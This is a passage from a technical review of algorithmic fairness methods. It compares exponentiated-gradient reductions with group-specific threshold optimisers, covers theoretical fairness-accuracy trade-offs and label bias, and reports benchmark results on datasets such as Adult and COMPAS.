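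These bounds describe the worst case, and ordinary sampling error is smaller. If the true TPR is 70 per cent, the rate observed in a sample of 50 has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Even so, a gap that EG closes completely in training could easily be ten points wide in use.

The theory deals with this by giving each constraint its own slack, which is wider for smaller groups. In practice, users tend to set the same slack for every group. Agarwal and colleagues did so in their experiments, and the `difference_bound` parameter is a single number. If that slack is tight, the algorithm corrects gaps in small groups that may be largely due to chance, and this can reduce accuracy without making the classifier any fairer to new people.

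Very flexible models cause a different problem. A model that fits its training data perfectly has a TPR of 100 per cent for every group in that data. It breaks no constraint, so EG returns the ordinary model, however unequal its error rates are for new people. The bounds account for this through a term called Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. For models that can fit any labels, the term is so large that the bounds guarantee nothing about new data.

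### Grid search

For users who want a single deterministic classifier, Agarwal and colleagues offer grid search as an alternative when there are few groups. Instead of solving the game, grid search trains one model for each setting in a fixed list of Lagrange multipliers, the weights on violations of the parity constraints. The user then picks the model with the preferred balance of error and parity. The method relies on every classifier in an equilibrium mixture being a best response to the equilibrium multipliers, which makes a model trained with those multipliers a natural candidate.

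With two groups and FNR parity, the list needs only one dimension, because choosing one group's cost fixes the other's. If δ_g is the extra cost of predicting positive for an actual positive in group g, then p_A × δ_A + p_B × δ_B is always zero. In the worked round, the two terms have opposite signs and cancel, since 0.25 × 0.25 and 0.15 × 0.417 are both about 0.0625. Equalized odds needs two dimensions for two groups and six for four groups. Trying ten values in each of six dimensions would require a million models.

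Fairlearn's GridSearch tries ten multipliers between −2 and 2 by default. It keeps the model with the lowest weighted sum of error and constraint violation, with equal weights unless the user changes them. For the two groups in the example, it would return the original classifier, because none of the refits comes closer to parity. Real features take many more values, so a single model usually gets closer to parity than it does here. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, grid search sometimes missed the smallest gaps on the training data but nearly matched EG on the test data.

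### Group labels and features

EG needs group labels only for training. A lender that does not record applicants' race when deciding on loans could therefore still use EG if it had race labels for past borrowers and the law allowed it to train on them.

Leaving the group out of the model's features can raise the error rate substantially. In the example, a model that used only the score would have to treat people with the same score alike, whatever their group. It could reach FNR parity most accurately by labelling nobody positive, which would give an overall error rate of 40 per cent instead of 29.3. Most real data are less extreme, because other features carry information about the group, as a postcode often does about race. The retrained model can then give more positive labels to people whose features are typical of true positives in group B. It does so less precisely than a separate cut-off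 would, because some members of group A share those features.

Published tests of EG differ in whether the model sees the sensitive attribute. Agarwal and colleagues included it among the features so that every method they compared had the same information. The version in AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, removes it by default through a setting called `drop_prot_attr`. Error rates reported for "exponentiated gradient" are therefore not directly comparable between a study that let the model see the group and one that did not.

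### The generalised version of March 2026

*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends EG to classifiers with more than two classes. Each training example gets one weight for every possible class, and the algorithm trains the model to predict the class with the highest weight. For two groups, the paper's version of equalized odds has 16 constraints with two classes and 100 with five. EG's update of the Lagrange multipliers still works well with this many constraints, because the worst-case number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of their number.

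Agarwal and colleagues made the unrealistic assumption that every refit finds the best possible classifier for its weights. Logistic regression, for example, may not, because it minimises a smooth substitute for the error rate. Boubekraoui and colleagues also dropped this assumption in their convergence proof, showing that if each refit comes within τ of the best value of L, the final distance from equilibrium grows by at most τ.

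The other addition is a constraint called combined parity, which requires equalized odds and equal selection rates at once. These goals conflict whenever base rates differ. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). A classifier can then meet both goals exactly only if its TPR equals its FPR, which means its predictions do not distinguish actual positives from actual negatives. Agarwal and colleagues had already pointed out that EG accepts several definitions of fairness together and that its guarantees become empty when the definitions contradict each other. Combined parity is useful only with some slack, as a compromise between the two goals.

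Boubekraoui and colleagues tested the combined-parity constraint with logistic regression on three standard binary datasets: Adult (income), COMPAS (reoffending) and German (credit risk). Combined parity narrowed the gaps in selection rates and error rates on all three. Constraining EG only to equal selection rates widened the error-rate gaps on Adult compared with no constraint. The original EG with an equalized-odds constraint did better than combined parity on equal opportunity, so a user who cares only about missed positives gains little from the new constraint.

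The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* warns that convergence can be slow and sensitive to the learning rate and tolerance, and that repeated retraining can require a lot of computation for large datasets or complex models. Boubekraoui and colleagues varied both settings on seven datasets with three or more classes. Results were stable on most of them and least stable on the two with the most classes. On a laptop, training a logistic regression took about 2 seconds without a constraint, 10 seconds with either equalized odds or equal selection rates, and 6 seconds with combined parity. Average prediction time did not increase.

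## What theory says about the rise in overall error

A parity requirement cannot lower the minimum overall error rate, because it can only rule out classifiers that a given set of features allows. If the most accurate of these classifiers meets the requirement, the minimum stays the same. Otherwise, the best remaining classifier is no more accurate than the one ruled out.

This argument holds for one population, one set of labels and one measure of error. It also concerns the best possible classifier, and trained models are rarely that good. In an experiment, a model with the fairness constraint can therefore have a lower error than one without it, for instance if the unconstrained model overfitted its training data or used a cut-off chosen to maximise something other than accuracy. Even then, a good enough search without the constraint would have found a model with an error at least as low.

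### The price of moving a cut-off

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out how the minimum error changes as the allowed gap between groups shrinks. They took the true probabilities as known, so their results describe the prediction problem rather than any training method. The minimum error stays flat until the allowed gap is as small as the most accurate classifier's gap. It then rises along a convex curve, so each further one-point reduction in the allowed gap adds at least as much error as the one before.

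Requiring parity does not raise overall error if the most accurate classifier already satisfies it. A perfect classifier does, and so does the best test for a disease that produces the same symptoms in every group, provided the test ignores group membership. The increase in error also tends to be small when the features reveal little about which group a truly positive person belongs to. Truly positive people in the two groups then have similar features, so any rule based on those features will miss them at similar rates.

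When parity does cost something, Menon and Williamson's formula gives the amount. For the overall error rate it becomes

extra error = average over all people of |2r − 1| × (probability that parity changes the person's label)

where r is the person's true probability of being positive. Changing the label of someone with r = 0.5 costs nothing, because either label is wrong half the time. At r = 0.6 the change adds 0.2 of an error on average, and at r = 0.9 it adds 0.8.

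In the invented example used earlier to explain the threshold optimiser, FNR parity moved the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.60 for one group and to 0.40 for the other. This changes the label of about a tenth of the population. All of these people have an r between 0.40 and 0.60, and each change adds only about 0.1 of an error on average. Multiplying the two figures gives the one-point rise in overall error.

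Closing half of the gap in that example raises overall error by about a quarter of a point. Moving the cut-offs half as far changes roughly half as many people's labels, and each change adds half as much error on average. For the same reason, allowing a small gap to remain avoids a disproportionately large share of the added error. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, used a classical argument from hypothesis testing to derive the most accurate classifiers under a range of group-fairness conditions, and built a method that sets group-specific cut-offs for a chosen level of disparity.

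### The extra cost of equalized odds

Equalized odds can raise overall error more than FNR parity does because, as Hardt and colleagues showed, it holds every group to the lowest ROC curve. In the invented example, both groups start with an error rate of 25 per cent. FNR parity raises it to 25.9 per cent in group A and 26.1 per cent in group B, a nearly equal increase. Equalized odds raises it to 28.6 per cent in A and 25.9 per cent in B. Nearly all of the additional error falls on group A, whose scores carry more information than equalized odds allows the classifier to use. If the two ROC curves had coincided, FNR parity would have produced equal FPRs by itself, and equalized odds would have added no further error.

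Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, trace the cost of parity to how well the features separate positives from negatives within each group. They measure this with Chernoff information,

C = −min over u between 0 and 1 of log Σ_x P₀(x)^(1−u) × P₁(x)^u

where P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of the features x among the group's true negatives and true positives. If the two distributions are identical, C is zero and the features are useless. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means 3 apart, C is 9/8.

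Dutta and colleagues proved that if C is lower in one group than in the other, adjusting the best classifiers to meet a group-fairness criterion reduces accuracy in at least one group. They measure accuracy by an exponent that bounds the error rate, but the bound is loose. When C is 9/8, it guarantees an error rate below 32 per cent, while the best classifier's actual error rate is 7 per cent. The exponent is therefore more useful for comparing groups than for predicting how much accuracy will be lost.

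Dutta and colleagues' main analysis assumes that half of each group is truly positive, so the groups have equal base rates and differ only in how informative their features are. Additional features that better separate positives from negatives in the worse-served group can then reduce the rise in overall error, and the paper derives a condition for when collecting such features helps.

### When the score or the model is too weak

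The tools themselves can also add to the measured rise in error. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed a case in which post-processing does no better than a coin toss, although an accurate fair classifier exists. Half the population has a positive true label. Group membership and the one other feature are each coded 0 or 1. Group membership matches the true label with probability 1 − ε, and the feature matches it with probability 1 − 2ε, for any ε between 0 and one quarter.

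When ε = 0.05, group membership predicts the label correctly 95 per cent of the time and the feature does so 90 per cent of the time. When the two disagree, group membership is more likely to be correct, so the most accurate classifier ignores the feature and labels everyone in group 1 positive and everyone in group 0 negative. Its error rate is 5 per cent, but its FNR is zero in group 1 and 100 per cent in group 0.

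A post-processor that uses only these labels and the groups cannot distinguish between members of the same group. To equalise the error rates, it has to give everyone the same chance of a positive label, which results in an error rate of 50 per cent. A classifier that used the feature alone would satisfy equalized odds with an error rate of 10 per cent. Parity therefore accounts for five points of the 45-point increase, and the other 40 come from correcting labels that had lost the useful information.

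The result is compatible with Hardt and colleagues' optimality theorem, which applies to scores that equal the true probabilities. Those probabilities depend on the feature. In group 1 they are 0.99 with the feature and 0.68 without it, and in group 0 they are 0.32 and 0.01. Cut-offs of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 would reproduce the fair classifier, so a threshold optimiser given these probabilities would also reach 10 per cent error.

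Post-processing can still fail when it has a score instead of labels. In a second example, Woodworth and colleagues use the same population but restrict the model to a linear formula with few inputs. Ordinary training picks group membership because it predicts slightly better than the feature. Everyone in a group then has the same score, so post-processing again produces a useless constant. A method that accounts for parity during training could have picked the feature. The exponentiated-gradient reduction (EG) may therefore have an advantage when the model has to be simple.

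The construction is extreme, since few real outcomes are 95 per cent predictable from group membership. It shows that the loss from post-processing has no useful general limit, but not that it is usually large. Woodworth and colleagues recommended training under an approximate constraint and then post-processing the result on fresh data. They also proved that learning the best fair classifier is computationally intractable in general. EG avoids this obstacle only through its assumption that every refit finds the best model.

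In real data, an estimate of the minimum possible error can help to separate the error due to parity from the error due to a poor method. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* uses people's groups and their probabilities of being positive to estimate this minimum for each level of slack. For FNR parity, EG and the other methods tested had errors above the estimated minimum on a simulated population, a set of images and the Adult income data. Many methods stayed above the minimum even when they were not required to be fair, and parity cannot explain that excess.

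The accuracy of the estimate depends on the probabilities, which the calculation uses in place of the recorded labels. For the Adult data, they came from a logistic regression. An overconfident model would make the estimated minimum too low. For example, a model that gave everyone a probability of 0 or 1 would imply that error-free prediction was possible.

### A worked example from published rates

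The simulation mentioned earlier from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* measures the cost for 20,000 people in two groups of equal size. The score is calibrated, and the base rates are 50 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B. The simulation first applies a cut-off of 0.50 to both groups, then lowers only group B's to 0.30. The last three columns of the table follow from the published rates and base rates.

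| Group and cut-off | FNR | FPR | False negatives per 10,000 members | False positives per 10,000 members | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.50 | 28.2% | 26.7% | 1,410 | 1,335 | 27.5% |
| B at 0.50 | 52.6% | 9.3% | 1,578 | 651 | 22.3% |
| B at 0.30 | 26.6% | 26.9% | 798 | 1,883 | 26.8% |

The gap between the false negative rates falls from 24.4 to 1.6 percentage points, and the overall error rate rises from 24.9 to 27.1 per cent. In group B, the new cut-off prevents 780 false negatives and adds 1,232 false positives, or 1.58 for each false negative prevented. The change is therefore worth making if a false negative is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false positive.

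Many decisions meet that condition. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites criminal justice estimates that failing to flag someone who reoffends is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone who does not. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, put the ratio for cancer screening well above ten. They propose choosing the ratio openly, then minimising the errors weighted by that ratio while keeping the groups' FNRs within a small tolerance of each other.

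Parity can still increase the weighted error when the ratio is high, though, because the ratio also changes the classifier that parity should be compared with. If a false negative is c times as bad as a false positive, the best common cut-off for a calibrated score is 1 / (1 + c). At a ratio of 1.6 that is about 0.38, so the original cut-off of 0.50 was too high for both groups. Part of the benefit of lowering group B's cut-off would therefore have been available without aiming for parity.

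The measured rise in overall error also depends on how the simulation closed the gap. The book does not give the distribution of the signal behind its scores, but it states that the signal separates positives from negatives equally well in both groups. Two bell curves 1.2 standard deviations apart reproduce all the published rates to within two percentage points. In that reconstruction, lowering only group B's cut-off raises the overall error rate by 2.2 points. Moving both cut-offs, to 0.60 for A and 0.39 for B, achieves parity with the smallest rise, 1.1 points. About half of the rise in the published example therefore comes from leaving group A's cut-off unchanged.

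The correction that reduces accuracy less raises group A's false negative rate from 27 to 40 per cent and misses slightly more actual positives in the whole population than before. Someone who wants parity because false negatives are harmful would probably prefer the correction that reduces accuracy more, a preference that the overall error rate does not reflect.

If false negatives are 2.3 times as bad as false positives, the best common cut-off in the reconstruction is 0.30, which gives an FNR of about 10 per cent in group A and 27 per cent in group B. The gap is still 18 points, and closing it would again move the cut-offs away from their optimum, which is now the point that minimises weighted errors.

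### What equal error rates rule out

The new cut-off in the simulation also reduced the precision of positive labels in group B, meaning the share of them that are correct, from 68.5 to 53.9 per cent. In group A, precision stayed at 73.1 per cent. Chouldechova showed that a difference of this kind is unavoidable, because the following identity holds for every classifier in every group:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − FNR)

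where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same FNR and the same precision, their FPRs must differ in proportion to p / (1 − p). With base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, group A's FPR would be 2.3 times group B's. All three quantities can be equal only if the base rates match or the classifier makes no false positives, leaving aside a classifier that finds no positives at all.

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, 44.9 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of White defendants had been rated high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be correct for either group. Both claims were accurate. In Chouldechova's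 data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended, so a score with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

The identity allows equal FNRs and equal precision as long as the FPRs differ. The conflict is therefore sharper for equalized odds than for FNR parity. The groups' ROC curves determine whether a pair of cut-offs can achieve both equal FNRs and equal precision. This is impossible in the simulation, where the curves nearly coincide, so cut-offs that equalise FNRs also equalise FPRs.

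Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Suppose that true positives have the same average score, x, in both groups and that true negatives have the same average score, y. If the score is also calibrated, the scores in each group add up to its number of true positives, so

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

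Solving for p gives y / (1 − x + y), which is the same for both groups. The base rates must therefore be equal unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

Both theorems concern conflicts between definitions of fairness, and they apply to human judges as much as to algorithms. Neither gives a figure for lost accuracy, but calibration connects them to it. When a given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in both groups, the most accurate rule uses the same cut-off for everyone, so using different cut-offs to equalise error rates loses some accuracy.

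### If the recorded labels are wrong

All of these results count an error whenever a classifier disagrees with the recorded label. Tang and Zhang state that they assume the recorded data are unbiased, but such data are often biased. Data on reoffending, for example, usually record rearrest, which depends partly on where the police patrol. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that equalized odds would then make a classifier equally good across groups at predicting policing. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object more broadly that researchers in this field assume from the start that fairness and accuracy are opposed.

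With biased labels, the measured error rate can rise while the true error rate falls. In the simulation above, every 10,000 members of group B include 7,000 recorded negatives. Suppose 1,000 of these are really unidentified positives, with scores distributed like those of the recorded positives. The classifier's FNR for group B is unchanged, but it now applies to 4,000 true positives instead of 3,000, and some of the apparent false positives are correct predictions.

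| Group B, per 10,000 members | Cut-off 0.50 | Cut-off 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors according to the records | 2,229 | 2,681 |
| True false negatives | 2,104 | 1,064 |
| True false positives | 177 | 1,149 |
| True errors | 2,281 | 2,213 |

Lowering the cut-off removes 68 errors, although it appears to add 452. It would leave the true number of errors unchanged if there were about 870 hidden positives, or roughly one in eight of the recorded negatives.

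The conclusion depends on the kind of label bias. If the unidentified positives mostly have low scores, perhaps because the same disadvantages affect both the score and the record, the measured FNR is too low and equal measured rates leave a real gap between the groups. If the records contain too many positives in group B, some of the 780 people whom the new cut-off seems to identify correctly are really additional false positives, and parity raises overall error by more than the measured amount. Anyone who appeals to biased labels therefore needs evidence about which labels are wrong and in which direction.

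Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested the argument by adding controlled amounts of bias to synthetic data. Because they had generated the data, they could score each model against both the biased labels and the original ones. Once they accounted for the bias in evaluation, the conflict between fairness and accuracy disappeared under their assumptions, and fairness could often improve accuracy.

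They also tested selection bias, in which the labels are correct but the sample is unrepresentative, and the results were worse. *How to be fair?* (2024), a later study of both kinds of bias, points out that every fairness-aware model in the original experiments failed under selection bias except a semi-supervised one, which also learned from unlabelled examples. In its own analysis, reweighting the training examples corrected selection bias but not label bias, so a method that suits one fault in the data can be wrong for another.

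The semi-supervised result in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) also assumes that the unlabelled data are fair. In the published reviews, one NeurIPS referee called this a critical limitation and noted that all the experiments were synthetic. The result does not carry over directly to FNR parity. A model's selection rate can be calculated without labels, but calculating its FNR requires knowing which people are truly positive.

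Dutta and colleagues make a related argument about biased features. They proved that whenever a fair classifier has less than the best accuracy on the available data, there are ideal feature distributions on which it is both fair and as accurate as possible. They recommend measuring accuracy on such ideal data. But the existence of these distributions is weak evidence, because the theorem does not establish that any real population has one.

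The argument of Dutta and colleagues also differs from the one about labels, because they assume that the recorded labels are correct and that the features are noisier for the disadvantaged group. A lender might, for example, be unable to tell from a short credit history that a borrower is reliable. Under these assumptions, the errors measured on today's data are real mistakes that affect people. An ideal dataset can explain why parity raises overall error, but the increase remains until the lender obtains better information about those borrowers.

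## Head-to-head experiments on benchmark data

In theory, no fair classifier beats a threshold optimiser that starts from the true probabilities, but EG may do better when the model is too simple to produce good scores. To find out which situation is more common, researchers have run both methods on the same public datasets and compared how much error each adds for the same reduction in the error-rate gap between groups. Most of these experiments require equalized odds, which can add more error than FNR parity alone.

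### The 2018 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues compared EG with Hardt and colleagues' threshold optimiser in the paper that introduced EG. They used four datasets.

| Dataset | People | Outcome to predict | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 48,842 | income above $50,000 | sex; in a second run, sex combined with race |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | reoffending | Black and White defendants |
| Law School | 20,649 | passing the bar exam | Black and White students |
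| Dutch census | 60,420 | having a prestigious occupation | sex |

The experiments used logistic regressions and boosted decision trees trained on three quarters of each dataset, and measured the error and the gap between groups on the remaining quarter. The exponentiated-gradient reduction ran at many levels of slack, from 0.001 to 0.1, while the threshold optimiser ran only at exact parity.

Almost every method closed most of the gap between groups with little effect on accuracy, except on the Dutch data, where error rose most in relative terms. Exponentiated gradient (EG) matched or beat the threshold optimiser on all four datasets, allowing for statistical uncertainty. The optimiser's gaps on the test data were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but an EG classifier sometimes achieved the same with lower error.

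Small test sets make EG's advantage less convincing, because they cannot distinguish exact parity from a modest gap. A quarter of the COMPAS data is about 1,980 people. If each of the two groups has 400 actual positives and a TPR of 65 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between their TPRs is 6.6 percentage points. A classifier with a real gap of four or five points could easily pass as equal. Allowing a gap of that size reduces error, so some of EG's advantage may have come from leaving a larger gap.

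### Unequal slack and unequal models

Cruz and Hardt argued that years of comparisons were distorted because the methods were allowed different amounts of slack. Finding the best cut-offs for exact parity is easy, but popular software could not find them for approximate parity. Researchers therefore tended to compare a threshold optimiser that closed the whole gap with other methods that closed only part of it. The linear programme described earlier can solve this problem by giving the threshold optimiser the same slack as the other methods.

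Cruz and Hardt also pointed out that the compared methods often start from models of different quality. If EG retrains boosted trees while the threshold optimiser corrects a logistic regression, EG's error may be lower only because boosted trees predict better. Using the same learning algorithm for both does not fully solve this, since one method may search longer or happen to find a better model.

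"Unprocessing" keeps the scores of a model trained under a fairness constraint but replaces its decisions with those from the most accurate cut-offs for each group, ignoring fairness. It uses the same linear programme as threshold optimisers, with the fairness slack set to one. The resulting error rate measures how good the underlying scores are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary model has an error rate of 20 per cent, which rises to 22.5 per cent when a threshold optimiser brings it to exact parity. An EG model has an error rate of 21.5 per cent and a gap of four points between groups. Neither fair classifier is better on both measures, since the EG model makes fewer errors but has the larger gap. If unprocessing the EG model then lowers its error rate to 19 per cent, its scores are better than the ordinary model's, regardless of how either method handles parity.

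A fair comparison would apply a threshold optimiser to the EG model's own scores, with a slack of four points. If the resulting error rate is 21.5 per cent or lower, separate cut-offs for each group meet the constraint at least as well as EG, and EG's apparent advantage came from its better scores.

Unprocessing has little effect on ordinary models because their scores tend to be roughly calibrated within each group, so a single cut-off is already the most accurate.

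### A test on 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt tested this on five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million people. The tasks were to predict income, employment, commuting time, public health insurance coverage and whether a person had recently moved. The groups were White, Black, Asian and other. They measured the gap as the largest difference in true positive rate or false positive rate between any two groups.

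For each task they trained 1,000 models of 20 kinds. Boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regressions appeared both on their own and combined with EG or other fairness methods. Each kind had 50 versions with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate or the number of trees. Cruz and Hardt then followed the same steps for every task:

1. Unprocess all 1,000 models on validation data.
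2. Select the one with the highest accuracy, whatever its gap.
3. Apply the linear programme to that model's scores at each level of slack, in steps of one percentage point.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

They repeated the five tasks with only the White and Black groups and added a sixth dataset from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, bringing the total to 11,000 models. In every case the threshold-optimised model matched or beat all the others at every size of gap, within 95 per cent confidence intervals. EG and FairGBM, a method that builds the constraint into boosted trees, came closest. Nothing like Woodworth and colleagues' constructed case, in which post-processing does no better than a coin toss, appeared in these data.

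On three of the five census tasks, a fairness method had helped to train the most accurate model after unprocessing. For predicting who had moved, that model was a set of boosted trees trained with grid search, the simpler relative of EG. For commuting time and employment, it was boosted trees trained on features from which a preprocessing step had removed correlations with race. The experiment therefore supports including fairness methods in a wide search for the best scores, then using a threshold optimiser to set the cut-offs last. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation some fairness methods use may explain part of their accuracy.

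Some of the tests were also more demanding than others. The most accurate income model had a gap of 38 points across four racial groups, but only 16 points between White and Black people. With just those two groups, the gap was already below one point for employment and for moving house, so it was hard to tell a good correction from a poor one on these tests. The medical data had only 23,380 training examples and gave the widest confidence intervals in the study. The threshold optimiser did as well as the other methods there too, but it could actually be moderately better or worse.

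All 11,000 models used tabular data; Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. Boosted trees predict well from tabular data, and Cruz and Hardt think the trees' scores are probably close to the true probabilities. In theory, that gives a threshold optimiser the advantage. They also did not test FNR parity separately, although the theorem that would explain their result covers both FNR parity and equalized odds.

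The two studies favour different methods, and each was co-written by an inventor of the method it favoured. Cruz, however, had also helped to develop FairGBM, one of the losing methods. The later study deserves more weight because it allowed every method the same departure from equal error rates and took account of differences between the underlying models. It also set the cut-offs on validation data, whereas Agarwal and colleagues had set them on the training data.

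### The difference in computing time

On the census tasks, EG took at least ten times as long to train as the boosted trees it was built on, and closer to 100 times as long on some datasets. Solving the linear programme took only a few seconds. EG also has to be retrained whenever the user wants a different slack, while a threshold optimiser can reuse the same scores.

The speed advantage depends on the software. The OxonFair toolkit (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tries many combinations of cut-offs, one for each group, without randomising. On the Adult data, with a constraint on selection rates, Fairlearn's reduction took 20 seconds for two groups and 47 seconds for five. OxonFair took less than a second for two groups, including training the model, but 43.5 seconds for five, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of groups. Cruz and Hardt's linear programme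 avoids that search.

### Comparisons from 2026

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, compared EG with post-processing for models trained on synthetic data. They generated the data under differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to limit how much anyone can learn about a single person. The original data were Adult, COMPAS, incomes in Utah and an artificial dataset with known biases. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds and tested every model on data without added noise.

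EG kept accuracy close to that of the uncorrected model but closed only part of the gap. Post-processing closed more of it and lost somewhat more accuracy. To compare classifiers that differ in both respects, Angelozzi and Arcolezi measured each one's distance from a perfect result:

distance = √( ½ × (1 − U)² + ½ × m² )

where U is accuracy and m is the gap in TPRs. Some comparisons used the F1 score, which combines precision with the TPR, or the gap in selection rates instead. For each set of conditions they took the better of two post-processors and the better of EG and grid search. Post-processing had the smaller distance in 79.2 per cent of 11,088 pairs. The average difference was 0.029.

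This measure gives the last few points of a gap less weight than accuracy. A classifier with 80 per cent accuracy and a gap of ten points has a distance of 0.158. Narrowing the gap to two points while losing two points of accuracy improves the distance only slightly, to 0.156. Post-processing's win therefore wasn't due to a formula that favours small gaps regardless of the accuracy lost.

The post-processors also used a separate sample of real data, while EG used only noisy synthetic data, although post-processing still did better when its sample had the same privacy protection. The study used the AIF360 toolkit, whose equalized-odds post-processor randomly changes yes-or-no labels instead of moving cut-offs on a score, and whose version of EG excludes the sensitive attribute from the model's inputs by default. Both choices can raise the error. The study is good evidence about these implementations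 on noisy data, but it does not show how large the difference would be between a score-based threshold optimiser and an EG model that uses the sensitive attribute.

*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) reached a similar result when it compared group-specific cut-offs with a training method other than EG. It tried 100 cut-offs for each of two groups on the scores of a logistic regression for the Adult data. The best combinations clearly beat the training method, which searches for several compromises between accuracy and fairness at once. However, the paper measured fairness by selection rates rather than error rates. It also chose the best cut-offs on the same test data it used to evaluate them, which slightly overstates their performance.

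Researchers can still introduce a confound by giving the methods different objectives. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), the threshold optimiser maximised balanced accuracy while the other methods used their default cut-offs. Measuring all of them by balanced accuracy roughly halved the median loss in the worst-affected subgroup.

### When parity holds only on the training data

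Comparing error at equal gaps is only useful if the gaps stay equal for new people. With EG they may not, because it enforces parity on the training data, and a model that fits those data perfectly has no gap there to correct.

Delaney and colleagues demonstrated this with Fairlearn's reduction and three tree-based models at their default settings, two trained on the Adult data and one on data about heart attack patients. All three fitted their training data perfectly and showed no FNR gap there. OxonFair instead set its cut-offs on validation data. The table gives the gaps in percentage points and the error rates on test data.

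| Model and data | Fairlearn: gap | Fairlearn: error | OxonFair: gap | OxonFair: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Adult | 8.8 | 19% | 1.1 | 19% |
| Random forest, Adult | 7.5 | 14% | 3.3 | 14% |
| XGBoost, heart attacks | 11.8 | 11% | 2.9 | 13% |

Because the constraint had no effect in training, the Fairlearn columns essentially describe the uncorrected models. The difference between the two error columns is therefore a rough measure of how much error OxonFair's cut-offs added. To the nearest percentage point, they added none on the Adult data and two points on the heart attack data. EG had the lower error rate on the heart attack data, but it did not close the gap at all.

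EG should do better with a less flexible model, such as a logistic regression or a set of shallow trees, because the model would then make errors on the training data that EG could balance. A threshold optimiser can fail in the same way if it uses the training data to set its cut-offs. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), for example, the optimiser seemed to widen a large gap in one last case, but this result reversed once the cut-offs came from held-out data.

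Held-out data reduce the problem but do not remove it, because a validation sample is also finite. OxonFair's gap rose from 0.6 points on the validation data to 2.9 on the test data for the heart attack model, and from 1.6 to 3.3 points for the random forest.

The same problem occurs in neural networks. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained networks on COMPAS and Adult with several penalties that discourage unequal treatment, but did not test EG or a threshold optimiser. On COMPAS, networks trained with and without penalties had larger gaps on new data than on the training data, especially when there were few training examples. Some penalties increased this difference, sometimes to twice that of the ordinary network.

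Laakom and colleagues also derived upper bounds on the discrepancy. For equalized odds, the bound depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and true label, so small groups again weaken the guarantee. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) calculates bounds for equalized odds and FNR parity, for classifiers with and without randomness. Such bounds can show a user that error rates that look equal in training may differ on new data.

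Laakom and colleagues reduced the problem for selection rates by drawing half of each training batch, the small set of examples that a network processes at once, from each group. With 2,500 COMPAS examples and sex as the sensitive attribute, balancing the batches cut one method's gap in selection rates on new data from 2.6 to 0.3 percentage points. It helped less with only 250 examples, where the gap fell from 5.6 to 4.2 points. The same approach might help with FNR parity if each batch contained enough actual positives from both groups, but the reported figures for balancing cover only selection rates.

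### EG and tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many tables. Given some labelled rows from a new table, it can make predictions for other rows without further training. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, developed a version called FairTFM and compared it with EG. FairTFM is pretrained to make predictions from internal representations that reveal as little as possible about the sensitive attribute. A setting controls how strongly it suppresses this information.

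One comparison covered 12 tasks from six datasets, including Adult, COMPAS, Law School and hospital records of diabetes patients. The table gives average test results for boosted trees (XGBoost), the same trees with EG constrained to FNR parity, the most accurate foundation model without a fairness constraint (TabICLv2), and two settings of FairTFM. The EG row uses whichever tolerance gave the smallest FNR gap.

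| Model | Overall error rate | AUC | FNR gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 22.0% | 0.803 | 8.5 |
| XGBoost with EG | 22.3% | 0.700 | 7.0 |
| TabICLv2 | 20.4% | 0.829 | 8.7 |
| FairTFM, weak suppression | 24.8% | 0.803 | 5.6 |
| FairTFM, strong suppression | 29.2% | 0.737 | 1.5 |

EG added only 0.3 points of error, but it closed less than a fifth of the gap. FairTFM closed more of the gap and added more error. These figures do not establish which method is more efficient, because closing the first part of a gap usually adds the least error. Cruz and Hardt warned about comparing methods at unequal slack in this way.

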